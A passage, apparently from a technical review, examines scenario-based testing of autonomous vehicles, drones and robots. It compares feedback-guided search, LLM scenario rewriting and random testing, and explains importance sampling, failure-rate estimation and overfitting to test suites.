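If the canyon drone repeatedly fails in strong gusts, engineers could lower the maximum permitted wind speed. The failures would then fall outside the domain, but the drone would be no better at handling gusts. The change makes sense only if operators can measure the wind and ground the drone when the wind is above the limit.

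### Who should approve a rewrite

A program can safely approve a small change to a value, such as raising a bike's speed from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s, if the new value is within the permitted range. New text needs more care. In Liao and colleagues' survey, 76% of responses on this topic described LLM-generated test scenarios as inaccurate, with problems such as impossible acceleration or contradictory events. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, and automatic checks can catch many of them, but a scenario can be physically possible and still test the wrong thing.

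LAST-V2X accepts rewritten scenarios automatically if they pass its checks and the matched run confirms a failure. This shows that bad information caused the failure, but not that the scenario still tests what the engineer originally asked. Bug2Scenario has human reviewers decide the cause, which is safer but takes much longer. A reasonable compromise would be for a developer to review every change to the traffic situation or the type of fault, and a sample of the purely numerical changes. Changes to a requirement should go to whoever is responsible for it, because they affect every test that uses it.

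Reviewers also need to see the original scenario. Suppose the bike test begins with the question of whether the car can handle a half-second camera failure, and a loop makes these changes:

| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera fails for half a second | Car stops safely |
| 2 | Camera fails for two seconds | Car stops safely |
| 3 | Camera fails for the whole approach | Car stops safely |
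| 4 | The test takes place at night | Car hits the bike |

Each change looks reasonable given the previous version, but the last test checks whether the car can drive at night without a camera. The original question was different, and its answer was yes. If the report includes only the collision, developers may spend time on a problem the requirement never covered.

LAST-V2X has some protection against this kind of drift, because its search cannot change the application, the car's manoeuvre, the list of vehicles or the type of junction. However, it can replace one fault with another, so a test of lost messages may become a test of frozen ones, which are more likely to cause a failure. The result is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the car can cope with lost messages.

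Text revision carries a greater risk because the LLM revises the latest version of the description rather than the original. Its instructions are to keep the place, the application and the basic traffic conflict, and to change as little as possible, but to make bolder changes if an earlier revision had no effect. Wu and colleagues do not report checking whether the eight successful revisions still tested what the original descriptions specified.

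Bug2Scenario handles this better by giving the LLM the original failure and its pattern again in every round. Some evidence from other tasks suggests that LLMs need this repetition. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that LLM agents generally did worse when they received a request through a series of edits than when they received only the final version. When filling in function calls, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place. A similar mistake in the bike test might be to apply the bike's new speed to the car.

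If the first diagnosis was wrong and the original is kept fixed, every later scenario will preserve the wrong cause. SPHINX similarly discards scenarios that no longer match its diagnosis. It is better to keep the original requirement and trace unchanged but let engineers revise the explanation. If a rewrite raises a new question, such as how the car drives at night without a camera, they can save it as a separate test and record the answer to the original question.

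## Whether feedback finds more than testing without it

Search and rewriting both find failures, but so does random testing. For example, LAST-V2X went from 7 to 32 confirmed failures after many extra attempts, and the same number of random attempts might have found some of those failures too. To learn whether feedback helps, researchers have to compare it with testing that uses the same resources without feedback.

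### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of feedback with random testing should give both methods the same range of scenarios, the same simulator and the same total time, including time for analysis. Suppose a simulation takes five minutes, and the feedback loop needs another five to read the trace and write the next scenario. In 100 hours, random testing completes 1,200 runs and the loop completes 600, so the loop's runs must reveal failures twice as often to find the same number.

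Researchers also need to repeat the comparison several times, because luck has a large effect on a single trial. If 5% of scenarios fail, random testing takes 20 runs on average to find the first failure, but about one trial in ten finds it within two runs and about one in ten takes more than 45.

Which method finds more can depend on what is counted. Suppose a loop reports 60 failures and random testing reports 20. Reruns confirm 40 of the loop's failures, which are of two kinds, and 15 of the random ones, which are of five kinds. Random testing has then exposed more weaknesses, even though the loop found more failures.

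A comparison between two clever methods still needs a random baseline. Without one, a 90% failure rate may only mean that almost any scenario in the permitted range causes a failure.

### The drone-testing competitions

Researchers have held a competition for drone-test generators every year since 2024. The generators test PX4 with its obstacle-avoidance module. Each one receives a flight mission and places box-shaped obstacles along the way. The goal is to make the drone fly dangerously close to an obstacle, defined as less than 1.5 metres away, without completely blocking its path.

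Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, describe the first contest. Each generator could run 200 simulations per mission, on identical computing resources, and then submitted the dangerous tests it had found. The organisers reran up to 20 of these several times and gave each run 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, 2 points if it came within 1 metre, and 1 point if it came within 1.5 metres. The score for a test was:

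10 × average points ÷ (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)

In a test with two obstacles, a four-minute flight that passes within 0.2 metres of one scores 3.1. With three obstacles, the same flight would score 1.4, so the formula gives higher scores to tests with fewer obstacles.

The top three generators in 2024 all used the results of earlier flights. WOGAN-UAV, the winner, trained a neural network to produce new tests, TUMB used Monte Carlo tree search, and CAMBA changed its obstacle layouts after reading the flight logs. AmbieGen, which relied on a path planner to estimate which layouts would force a long detour, came fifth of seven. The ranking suggests that feedback helps, but the organisers' baseline was another search tool, Surrealist, so the contest didn't measure how well random testing would have done.

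The 2025 contest came closer to answering that. The budget was 100 simulations per mission, and the final ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to the failure score and one-quarter to the variety of the obstacle layouts. Shrinah and Bennett (2025), in *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation*, give the results for the three missions:

| Generator | Dangerous tests submitted | Confirmed when rerun | Failure score | Final rank |
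|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random | 114 | 24 of 57 | 17.26 | 1 |
| Evolv-1 | 116 | 20 of 60 | 13.04 | 2 |
| TGen-UQ | 17 | 2 of 17 | 1.95 | 3 |
| PALM | 216 | 40 of 60 | 4.52 | 4 (tied) |
| Surrealist | 70 | 15 of 38 | 6.21 | 4 (tied) |
| OptObstacles | 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.44 | 6 |

The winner of the ICST 2025 Tool Competition used no feedback from the full simulator. Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues (2025) describe the runner-up, an evolutionary search, in *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*. *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes the third-place tool, which used a form of reinforcement learning.

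The ranking depends heavily on the scoring rules. PALM had the most confirmed failures but finished joint fourth, partly because it used up to three obstacles. TGen-UQ came third with only two confirmed failures because its layouts were varied, which is easier to achieve with 17 tests than with 216. The low confirmation rates also show that a test that produced a dangerous flight in one simulation was often safe on average.

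### How a random generator won

*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the winning entry. It places the first obstacle across the drone's route, with one-third of the obstacle's length on one side and two-thirds on the other. The planner tends to choose paths that keep the drone pointing towards its goal, so the drone usually flies close along the shorter part. A second obstacle, at right angles to the first, stops the drone from swinging wide as it turns back. The generator picks the remaining sizes, angles and positions at random.

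The generator then tries each layout in a fast simulator, which runs the drone's real path planner but replaces the flight physics with a few simple rules. If the predicted distance is under 1.5 metres, the generator runs the test in the full simulator and keeps it if the drone comes that close there too. The next layout comes from the same random process whatever the result.

Shrinah and Bennett estimate that 1,000 tests take about 100 hours in the full simulator and 1.5 hours in the fast one. The competition limited only full simulations, so screening layouts in the fast simulator did not count toward the limit. Even if it had, screening 1,000 layouts would have added only 1.5 hours to the 10 hours needed for 100 full simulations.

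This is strong evidence that a tester who understands the system can do well without feedback, but weaker evidence about random testing in general, since a generator that scattered boxes around the arena would probably have done much worse. Shrinah and Eder had also observed that two obstacles were enough to force the drone onto an S-shaped path, so in effect they used what they had learned from earlier flights to design the generator.

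The random generator's win was also fairly narrow. Evolv-1 had the higher failure score on two of the three missions, and the random generator led overall only because of the third, where it scored 9.30 against Evolv-1's 1.08. Each generator had only one test suite per mission, so repeating the comparison could easily have reversed the result. Screening and feedback can also be combined. Shrinah and Bennett later proposed an evolutionary search that uses a neural network, trained on the fast simulator's predictions, to score 1,000 layouts in about a minute.

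### The 2026 ranking

In 2026, half of the weight went to the failure score, a quarter to varied obstacle layouts and a quarter to varied flight paths. ICST, a software-testing conference that organised the contest jointly with a workshop, announced that each venue would rank its own entrants. Shrinah and colleagues later used the published data to score the tools together, and added their own surrogate-based generator:

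| Generator | Confirmed when rerun | Failure score, three missions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 47.7 | 1 |
| Surrogate-based generator | 58 of 60 | 31.9 | 2 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 16.9 | 3 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 20.7 | 4 |

Removing the surrogate-based generator leaves the other three in the same order. TLQD ranked above Surrealist, despite a lower failure score, because its tests produced much more varied flight paths.

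Shrinah and colleagues also rescored the 2025 contest, using data from *ICST 2025 UAV testing competition* (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2025). The surrogate-based generator came first, ahead of the random one. This could be evidence for feedback, because the surrogate had learned from earlier simulations, but those simulations did not count towards the 100-simulation budget. The random generator had only its fast simulator and its designers' knowledge. The 2026 comparison had no random baseline.

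### Random testing in the falsification competition

The falsification competition that Khandait and colleagues describe includes random testing. When the input format is fixed, the competition covers 29 requirements for simulated systems such as a car's gearbox. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Random testing broke 15 requirements in every trial, broke another six in some trials, and never broke the remaining eight.

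Five of the gearbox requirements show how much the benefit of feedback varies. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful trials and, where fewer than ten trials succeeded, the number that did. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, with feedback at each step of a run based on how much the system's current behaviour contributes to breaking the requirement.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | ARIsTEO |
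|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in third gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 1.5 | 13 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Keep the engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 18.8 | 20.7 | 52.4 (7 trials) | 22.2 |
| Stay in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 47.9 | 23.3 | 40.4 | 31.4 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, keep speed below 50 for the first 8 s | 472.2 | 53.3 | 252.4 | 981.8 (4 trials) |
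| Keep speed below 120 for 20 s | Never | 30.7 | 472.6 (8 trials) | Never |

For the first two requirements, feedback made little difference or made things worse. It helped most with the last two, where failures are rare, but that depended on the tool. On the fourth requirement, CRLFal needed about a ninth as many simulations as random testing, while ARIsTEO found no failure in six of ten trials.

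The format of the inputs can matter more than the testing method. One requirement was to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the throttle and brake could change at most once every five seconds, random testing violated this requirement in all ten trials, after an average of 20.5 simulations. With a freer input format, it did so in only one trial, after 923 simulations. A researcher who gave a new tool the first format and random testing the second could credit the tool with an improvement that came entirely from the format.

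An independent checker confirmed most of the reported failures, which makes these results more trustworthy than a tool's own count. They still don't measure total effort, because participants used their own computers and the simulation counts leave out the time spent training models or preparing the tools. ATheNA's developers, for example, studied each simulated system and wrote a custom scoring function for each requirement. Even with this preparation, ATheNA needed 83 simulations on average to break the 4,750 rpm limit, while random testing needed 19.

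There is less evidence from driving. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for self-driving cars that included a random baseline. But only one tool entered, and the contest evaluated how to order tests, not how to generate new ones.

### Teach-to-Crash: two LLMs and a stagnation rule

*Teach-to-Crash* is a more direct attempt to use feedback in driving tests. The aim is to make one of two other cars collide with the car under test on a simulated motorway in CARLA. The system divides the area around the car under test into eight positions, such as front-left or directly ahead. A scenario lasts up to 60 seconds and gives each of the other cars a position and a speed for every 10-second segment.

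A small LLM, the "student" (GPT-5 nano), writes ten scenarios at a time from a prompt that includes the outcomes of the last ten runs. A stronger LLM, the "teacher" (GPT-5 mini), receives the same outcomes and sometimes gives the student a line of advice, for example to have one car cut in earlier while the other blocks the escape route.

The program calls the teacher when the search seems to have stalled. After each batch, it looks at the last ten runs and checks two conditions:

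- The collision rate is at least 90%, or at least 2 percentage points above its reference value.
- The average time to a collision is at most 12 seconds, or at least 1 second below its reference value.

If both conditions hold, the student continues alone and the current values become the new reference. If either fails, the teacher gives advice for the next batch.

Under this rule, the program may call the teacher even when every recent scenario ended in a collision. Suppose the reference values are 80% and 17 seconds, and the latest ten scenarios all ended in a collision, after 16.5 seconds on average. The program still calls the teacher, because the average time has neither reached 12 seconds nor fallen by a full second. In the experiments, collisions happened after 17 to 19 seconds on average, so the search probably seldom met the 12-second target. The researchers intended to use the teacher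 infrequently, but 78% of the scenarios in one setting and 90% in the other followed its advice.

### What the collision counts mean

The researchers compared Teach-to-Crash with PAFOT, a genetic search that uses the same positions around the car, and with ChatScene, which uses an LLM without feedback. The car under test used CARLA's built-in autopilot, with a target speed of 60 mph in one setting and 48 mph in the other. They ran each method ten times in each setting, and Teach-to-Crash tried about 450 scenarios per run.

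| Result | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that ended in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Average time to the collision | 18.3 s | 23.7 s | 30.3 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 136 | 179 | 42 (60 mph only) |
| Avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios, 60 mph | 36.7 | 24.0 | 12.4 |
| Avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios, 48 mph | 72.5 | 24.7 | 59.5 |

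On these figures, the genetic search would be the better choice for a tester who wants the most collisions per hour of simulation. The researchers suggest that in a few runs the search placed a car right beside the car under test, causing a burst of nearly instant collisions.

But PAFOT's figures are inconsistent. At 48 mph, its collisions happened after 25 seconds on average. Even if every scenario ended in a collision, that would allow only 3,600 ÷ 25 = 144 collisions per hour, yet the reported rate is 197. With its actual collision rate, and 60 seconds for each scenario without a collision, it should find about 91 per hour. Unless the researchers measured simulated time differently for PAFOT, at least one of the figures is wrong, so it isn't clear which method is faster.

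A collision also doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the autopilot. The researchers call a collision avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. Their formula for stopping distance leaves out reaction time. At 60 mph it gives 57 metres, and a reaction time of half a second would add another 13. Still, the measure is more informative than a raw collision count. At 48 mph, ChatScene produced more than twice as many avoidable collisions as PAFOT, even though only PAFOT used feedback.

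Teach-to-Crash also found the most distinct failures, about 404 per run, but the definition of "distinct" is very loose. Two collisions count as different if the planned positions or speed ranges differ in any of the six segments. The average collision happened in the second segment, so the simulator usually didn't run the last four. Two identical collisions could therefore count as different because the plans for the segments after the crash differed.

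### Why the ablation does not isolate feedback

The researchers also divided Teach-to-Crash's own scenarios into those with and without advice from the teacher:

| Target speed | Teacher's advice | Scenarios | Collisions | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | Yes | 3,493 | 3,164 | 90.8% |
| 60 mph | No | 1,000 | 929 | 92.6% |
| 48 mph | Yes | 4,028 | 3,638 | 90.3% |
| 48 mph | No | 470 | 432 | 91.8% |

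Scenarios with advice made up about the same share of collisions as of all scenarios, as one would expect if the advice had no effect. At 60 mph, they were 78% of the scenarios and accounted for 77% of the collisions, the figure the paper emphasises. At 48 mph, they were 90% of the scenarios and accounted for 89% of the collisions.

For 60 mph, the paper also gives 98 collisions per hour with advice and 29 without it. These roughly add up to the overall rate of 128, so they are each group's share of the total and don't show that advice made the search three times as fast.

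The slightly lower collision rate with advice doesn't show that the teacher did harm, either. The program called the teacher only when the search seemed to have stalled, so the situations with advice may have been harder. In a fair test, the program would choose at random whether to call the teacher each time the search stalled.

Even that would measure only the value of the teacher. The student always saw the last ten outcomes, so the scenarios "without the teacher" still had feedback. ChatScene had no feedback, but it also wrote scenarios differently. To isolate the effect of feedback, the researchers would need to run the student with and without the list of outcomes, in separate trials, keeping everything else the same. They would also need a program that picks positions and speeds at random for comparison, since two cars that spend a minute close to the car under test may hit it often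 by chance.

Teach-to-Crash shows that a pair of small LLMs can produce many collisions in one motorway setting, but it provides almost no evidence that feedback was the reason. The researchers acknowledge that they did not isolate the teacher's effect, and they do not report the time or cost of the LLM calls.

### What practitioners report about effort

In the study at ANYbotics, the three-month integration took about 80% of one researcher's time, plus regular help from the company's engineers. Most of this work went into connecting the testing tools to the robot's software and simulator, which random testing would have needed too. Using feedback probably added little work, because the search tool already existed.

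After a pilot, the company used the tool for six months to test five versions of its navigation software. Khatiri and colleagues surveyed eight engineers, three of whom had used the tool themselves. All eight rated it effective or very effective at finding previously unknown failures. Only three of the eight said it was significantly more efficient than their existing methods, while four found it comparably efficient and saw automation as the main benefit. Agrawal and colleagues' interview estimate was also about automation.

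When asked where the tool was most useful, all eight engineers chose regression testing and five chose exploratory testing. A search had produced the regression scenarios, but much of their value came from reusing them without further feedback.

The pilot results help explain this. Khatiri and colleagues generated 429 tests against an early navigation program, which succeeded in 40.3% of them. A newer program succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests. They then repeated the search against the newer program, which succeeded in 68.3% of the resulting 422 tests. The difference of 2.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so overall the old suite was about as hard for the newer program as one made for it.

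But the average hides some large changes. In tests with two cylinders, the newer program's success rate was 98.3% on the old suite and 76.3% on the new one. Someone who only reran the old tests would have concluded that cylinders were no longer a problem. With two offset boxes, the success rate instead rose from 69.2% on the old suite to 89.8% on the new one. The study had no random baseline, so a fresh set of random tests might also have exposed the weakness with cylinders.

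### When feedback is worth the trouble

Feedback is most likely to help when failures are rare and the margin by which a run passes indicates how to change the next scenario. If one scenario in ten fails, random testing finds a failure about every ten runs, and a search can save little time. If one in a thousand fails, random testing takes about 1,000 runs to find a failure, or 83 hours at five minutes per run, and even a mediocre search could save days. The gearbox results fit this pattern, although some tools did worse than random testing even on hard requirements.

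Some improvements take less effort than building a feedback loop and are worth trying first. Testers can use what they know about the system to narrow the range of scenarios, and screen out unpromising ones in a fast simulator. The 2025 drone contest suggests that this approach can be enough to compete with an evolutionary search, at least with a limit of 100 simulations. It works less well when nobody knows where the weaknesses are, or when the fast simulator leaves out the part of the system that fails.

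A fixed test suite is better than a feedback loop for comparing two versions of the software, because both versions are given the same tests. The cylinder tests show that testers should still generate new scenarios after a major change. The evidence for loops that rely on an LLM to interpret the trace is too weak to justify much extra cost per run.

Testers can also measure the benefit on their own system. With a budget of 1,000 simulations, they could use 200 for random scenarios from the same ranges and let the loop choose the other 800. If the random runs find as many distinct, confirmed failures per hour as the loop, the testers can switch the loop off and do more random runs instead.

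## When to stop and what the results allow one to claim

A guided search can make almost any system look dangerous. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulated scenario where another vehicle cuts in. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, and chose the errors in three ways:

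| How they chose the errors | Runs | Share that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from an assumed distribution | 2,000 | 0% |
| With a diffusion model trained on the most dangerous runs | 300 | 3.1% |
| With adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

The planner was the same each time, so 3.1% and 94.6% measure how good each method is at producing collisions, not how often the planner would crash on the road. To estimate a failure rate, a tester also needs to know how often the tested scenarios occur in normal use.

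### From failures found to a failure rate

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure rate as the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it would meet in use. If testers have divided the scenarios into types, they can multiply each type's failure rate by its share of normal driving and add up the results. Here is an invented example:

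| Type of scenario | Share of driving | Failure rate in tests | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Crossing a junction | 9.9% | 0.5% | 0.050% |
| Meeting a wrong-way driver | 0.1% | 40% | 0.040% |

The overall failure rate is about 0.1%. A tester who ran equal numbers of each type and counted the failures would have got 13.5%.

*Importance sampling* applies the same correction to individual scenarios. The tester deliberately runs dangerous scenarios more often than they would occur, and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

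estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed runs ÷ number of runs

weight = probability of the scenario in use ÷ probability of the scenario in the test

In the braking example, where speeds from 8 to 16 m/s and distances from 20 to 60 metres are all equally likely, 4.6% of scenarios fail. If the tester samples only speeds from 12 to 16 m/s and distances from 20 to 30 metres, about 36.4% fail. This smaller region covers 4 × 10 = 40 of the original 8 × 40 = 320 units, so each failure gets a weight of 40/320, or one-eighth, which gives the correct rate of 4.6%.

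This approach gives a more precise estimate. With 100 runs, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points when sampling uniformly over the whole range. Uniform sampling would need about 1,200 runs to be as precise.

### How the estimate can be too low

If the tester narrows the range further, to speeds from 14 to 16 m/s, the estimated failure rate will be too low because it leaves out the failures at lower speeds. About 63% of the scenarios in this range fail, and each failure has a weight of one-sixteenth, so the estimate is 3.9%. The standard error falls to 0.3 points, half its previous value, but it does not account for the omitted failures.

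Importance sampling requires that the test can produce every scenario in which the system could fail in use. Even then, some of those scenarios may be so unlikely in the test that they never come up. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) proves that this can make the estimated failure probability far too low while its measured error stays small.

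Their proof uses a normally distributed quantity, which could be the crosswind on a drone. Suppose the drone fails when the wind from the left is more than 3 standard deviations above average, or when the wind from the right is more than 2. The true failure rate is 2.4%. A tester who knows only about the first weakness centres the test on strong wind from the left. Each run then has a probability of about 3 in 10 million of including a strong enough wind from the right, so the tester will almost certainly not see one in 10,000 runs. The tester will report a failure rate of about 0.135%, with a standard error of 0.0025 percentage points, when the true rate is 18 times as high.

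Arief and colleagues' solution is to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. They first train a classifier to draw a deliberately wide boundary around the failures, then estimate the probability that a scenario falls inside it. If the classifier is poor, the limit is too high but still valid. This guarantee assumes that any scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails. The assumption holds for the braking test, where more speed or less distance is always worse, but it would not hold for a crossing where a faster car gets past before the pedestrian steps out.

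### Estimates for driving systems

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used importance sampling to test driving software on a simulated stretch of motorway with five other vehicles. They used the cross-entropy method to learn which starting positions, speeds and driving styles led to near collisions. Sampling from the learned distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

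This speed-up doesn't include the simulations used for learning. In one test, the guided estimate had a standard error of 8.9 per million after 100,000 runs, compared with 14.1 per million for random sampling. Random sampling would have needed about 250,000 runs to match that precision, but the learning stage had already used 500,000. The method would save time only if testers could reuse the learned distribution or needed a more precise estimate.

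For a second driving system, which used camera images, the guided estimates were 33% to 56% lower than the random ones at all four danger thresholds. The largest gap was about 2.5 standard errors. The gaps may be due to chance, since the four thresholds count many of the same events, but they could also arise if the guided sampler had missed some kinds of failure.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) tests OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, using *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of runs bring the car within 10 metres of another vehicle, a tenth of those bring it within 3 metres, and a tenth of those end in a collision, the collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. At each level, the program keeps the most dangerous runs and makes small random changes to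 them. Norden and colleagues estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, with about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that consulted practitioners, reports that some companies already use similar methods but find them hard to apply when scenarios have many parameters.

Later work changes the behaviour of the surrounding traffic during the run. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that occasional hostile manoeuvres could greatly reduce the required test distance without biasing the estimate. Suppose the test raises the probability that a driver cuts in from 0.001 to 0.1. A run then gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01 if the driver cuts in and 0.999 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 if not. If the test changes several decisions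 in a run, the run's weight is the product of the weights for those decisions.

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose these manoeuvres. In one motorway test, the driving software crashed in 0.32% of runs with the hostile traffic and 0.000016% with natural traffic, a 20,000-fold difference. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 runs with hostile traffic and 190 million with natural traffic. The researchers checked the answer with 234 million natural tests, which is much stronger evidence than a speed-up alone. A different way of training the network produced more crashes but underestimated the crash rate.

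Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the latest version of this approach in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. At that rate, ordinary random simulation would also have found many crashes.

The comparison with human drivers depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. But Liu and colleagues had tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to match crash statistics, so the agreement is partly a result of that tuning. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out any crash caused by failing to detect something.

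Newer methods try to avoid missing whole groups of failures. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several samplers to cover separate failure regions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) checks a learned sampler against failures found by random simulation. The sampler reached a coverage of 0.80 and missed a few very rare failures. This check is possible only when random simulation can also find failures, and testers need the learned sampler least in those cases.

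### What a run of passes shows

If a system passes every one of n independent random runs, its failure rate is probably low. For a failure rate p, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of roughly:

p = 3 ÷ n

Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs without a collision support an upper limit of 0.15% on the collision rate. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no collisions.

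The same reasoning works for distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the formula from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned. To show that a failure rate is below a chosen limit, the vehicle has to drive without a failure for:

distance = −ln(0.05) ÷ limit

To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle crashes less often than the human rate of 3 crashes per million miles, testers need about a million miles without a crash. If a crash happens on the way, the vehicle has failed the test. Testers should decide in advance how far to drive and how many crashes to allow. A test planned from the start to allow one crash in 1.58 million miles would also give 95% confidence. But if testers extend the drive to 1.58 million miles only after a crash, a vehicle exactly at the human rate has two chances to pass,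 and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

None of this works when a search chooses the scenarios. Suppose a search on the braking test gets stuck at a distance of 40 metres and varies only the speed. The car always has room to stop, so it passes all 300 runs. The formula would put the failure rate below 1%, but the true rate is 4.6%. A better search would have found the failures quickly. If a good search finds none, that is encouraging, but the formula can't turn the result into a failure rate because the runs were neither independent nor representative of normal use. Similarly, adaptive stress testing can at best put an upper bound on the probability of any single failure, as Koren and colleagues point out, and many unlikely failures can add up to a high total probability.

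Feedback can still be combined with statistical estimation if it stops before the measurement starts. O'Kelly and colleagues first learned which scenarios were dangerous, then fixed the scenario distribution and drew new scenarios from it for the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes error bounds for weighted estimates that hold for a finite number of runs, whereas the usual standard errors are reliable only for large samples.

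### Getting better at the tests without getting much safer

Developers usually fix the failures that testers find and then rerun the same scenarios. After a few rounds, the software may *overfit* to those scenarios, passing nearly all of them while being much less safe than the pass rate suggests.

In the braking test, the car fails at 15 m/s and 25 metres. If developers increase its braking from 6 to 6.5 m/s², it stops in 24.8 metres and passes. On a regression suite that contains only this scenario, the failure rate falls from 100% to zero. Over the whole range, it falls from 4.6% to 3.3%, so the fix is a real improvement but a much smaller one than the result on the suite implies.

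Some fixes barely reduce the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a thousand of these would reduce failures about as much as fixing one bug that appears every five years. A search that ignores how likely scenarios are may find mostly bugs that rarely cause failures.

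Overfitting can also happen when nobody tunes the software to the tests. Suppose developers have ten versions that all fail 5% of the time, and they test each on 100 scenarios. If the results are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one version will fail two or fewer scenarios. The developers will naturally choose that version and report a failure rate of 2% or less, but it will still fail 5% of the time on new scenarios.

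### Keeping discovery and assessment apart

The remedy is to measure the final failure rate on *held-out* scenarios, which played no part in finding or fixing failures. The scenarios then have three different uses:

| Scenarios | Purpose | When developers see the details |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find and explain new failures | Immediately |
| Regression | Check that old failures have not returned | Immediately |
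| Final assessment | Estimate the failure rate of one fixed version | After the assessment |

If developers change the software in response to a failure in the final assessment, the scenario that exposed the failure becomes a regression test. The new version then needs a new assessment with previously unused scenarios.

The easiest way to get new scenarios is to keep the same ranges and use fresh random seeds. Testers can then check whether a fix works for other speeds, distances and traffic, but not how the software handles types of situation outside those ranges. They should therefore also hold back some entire types, such as roundabouts.

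Liu and colleagues randomise the starting positions and behaviour of the traffic on every lap, partly to make the test harder to game. Norden and colleagues state that repeated testing on a fixed set leads to overfitting and false confidence, but they don't measure the effect. The ANYbotics study comes closer to measuring it. Its newer navigation program did much worse on new tests with two cylinders than on the old ones. But the researchers had used that same program to find the new tests, so those tests were bound to focus on its weaknesses.

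Testers can also check whether a known failure recurs under slightly different conditions. Warner and colleagues moved the point where the other vehicle cut in by 5 metres in each direction and applied the position errors their search had learned to use. All 100 runs in each direction ended in a collision, so the weakness wasn't specific to one distance.

### Four rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to stop testing when the budget runs out. This limits the cost, but it makes the amount of testing depend on the money available rather than on what the tests have found. A search that was still finding a new kind of failure every hour would stop at the same point as one that had found nothing for a week.

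It is sensible to end a search when it stops finding new kinds of failure, but the search may just be stuck. In Warner and colleagues' tests, adaptive stress testing made the truck crash in almost every run, but the crashes were similar. The diffusion model found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur. It therefore makes sense to try a different search method or new starting points before stopping testing altogether.

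With random sampling, testers can use the Good–Turing rule to estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind. The estimate is roughly the number of kinds seen only once, divided by the total number of failures. If 3 of 40 failures are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 7.5%. The estimate depends on how the testers define a kind, and it doesn't apply to a search that favours some failures over others.

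*The tests have covered the operational design domain.* Testers typically divide the domain into cells, for example by speed and weather, and stop when every cell has a test. This can reveal untested conditions, but the result depends on the size of the cells. If we divide the braking test into two speed ranges and two distance ranges and test the middle of each cell, we reach 100% coverage and the car passes all four tests. With four ranges of each, we also reach 100% coverage, but the car fails one of the sixteen tests.

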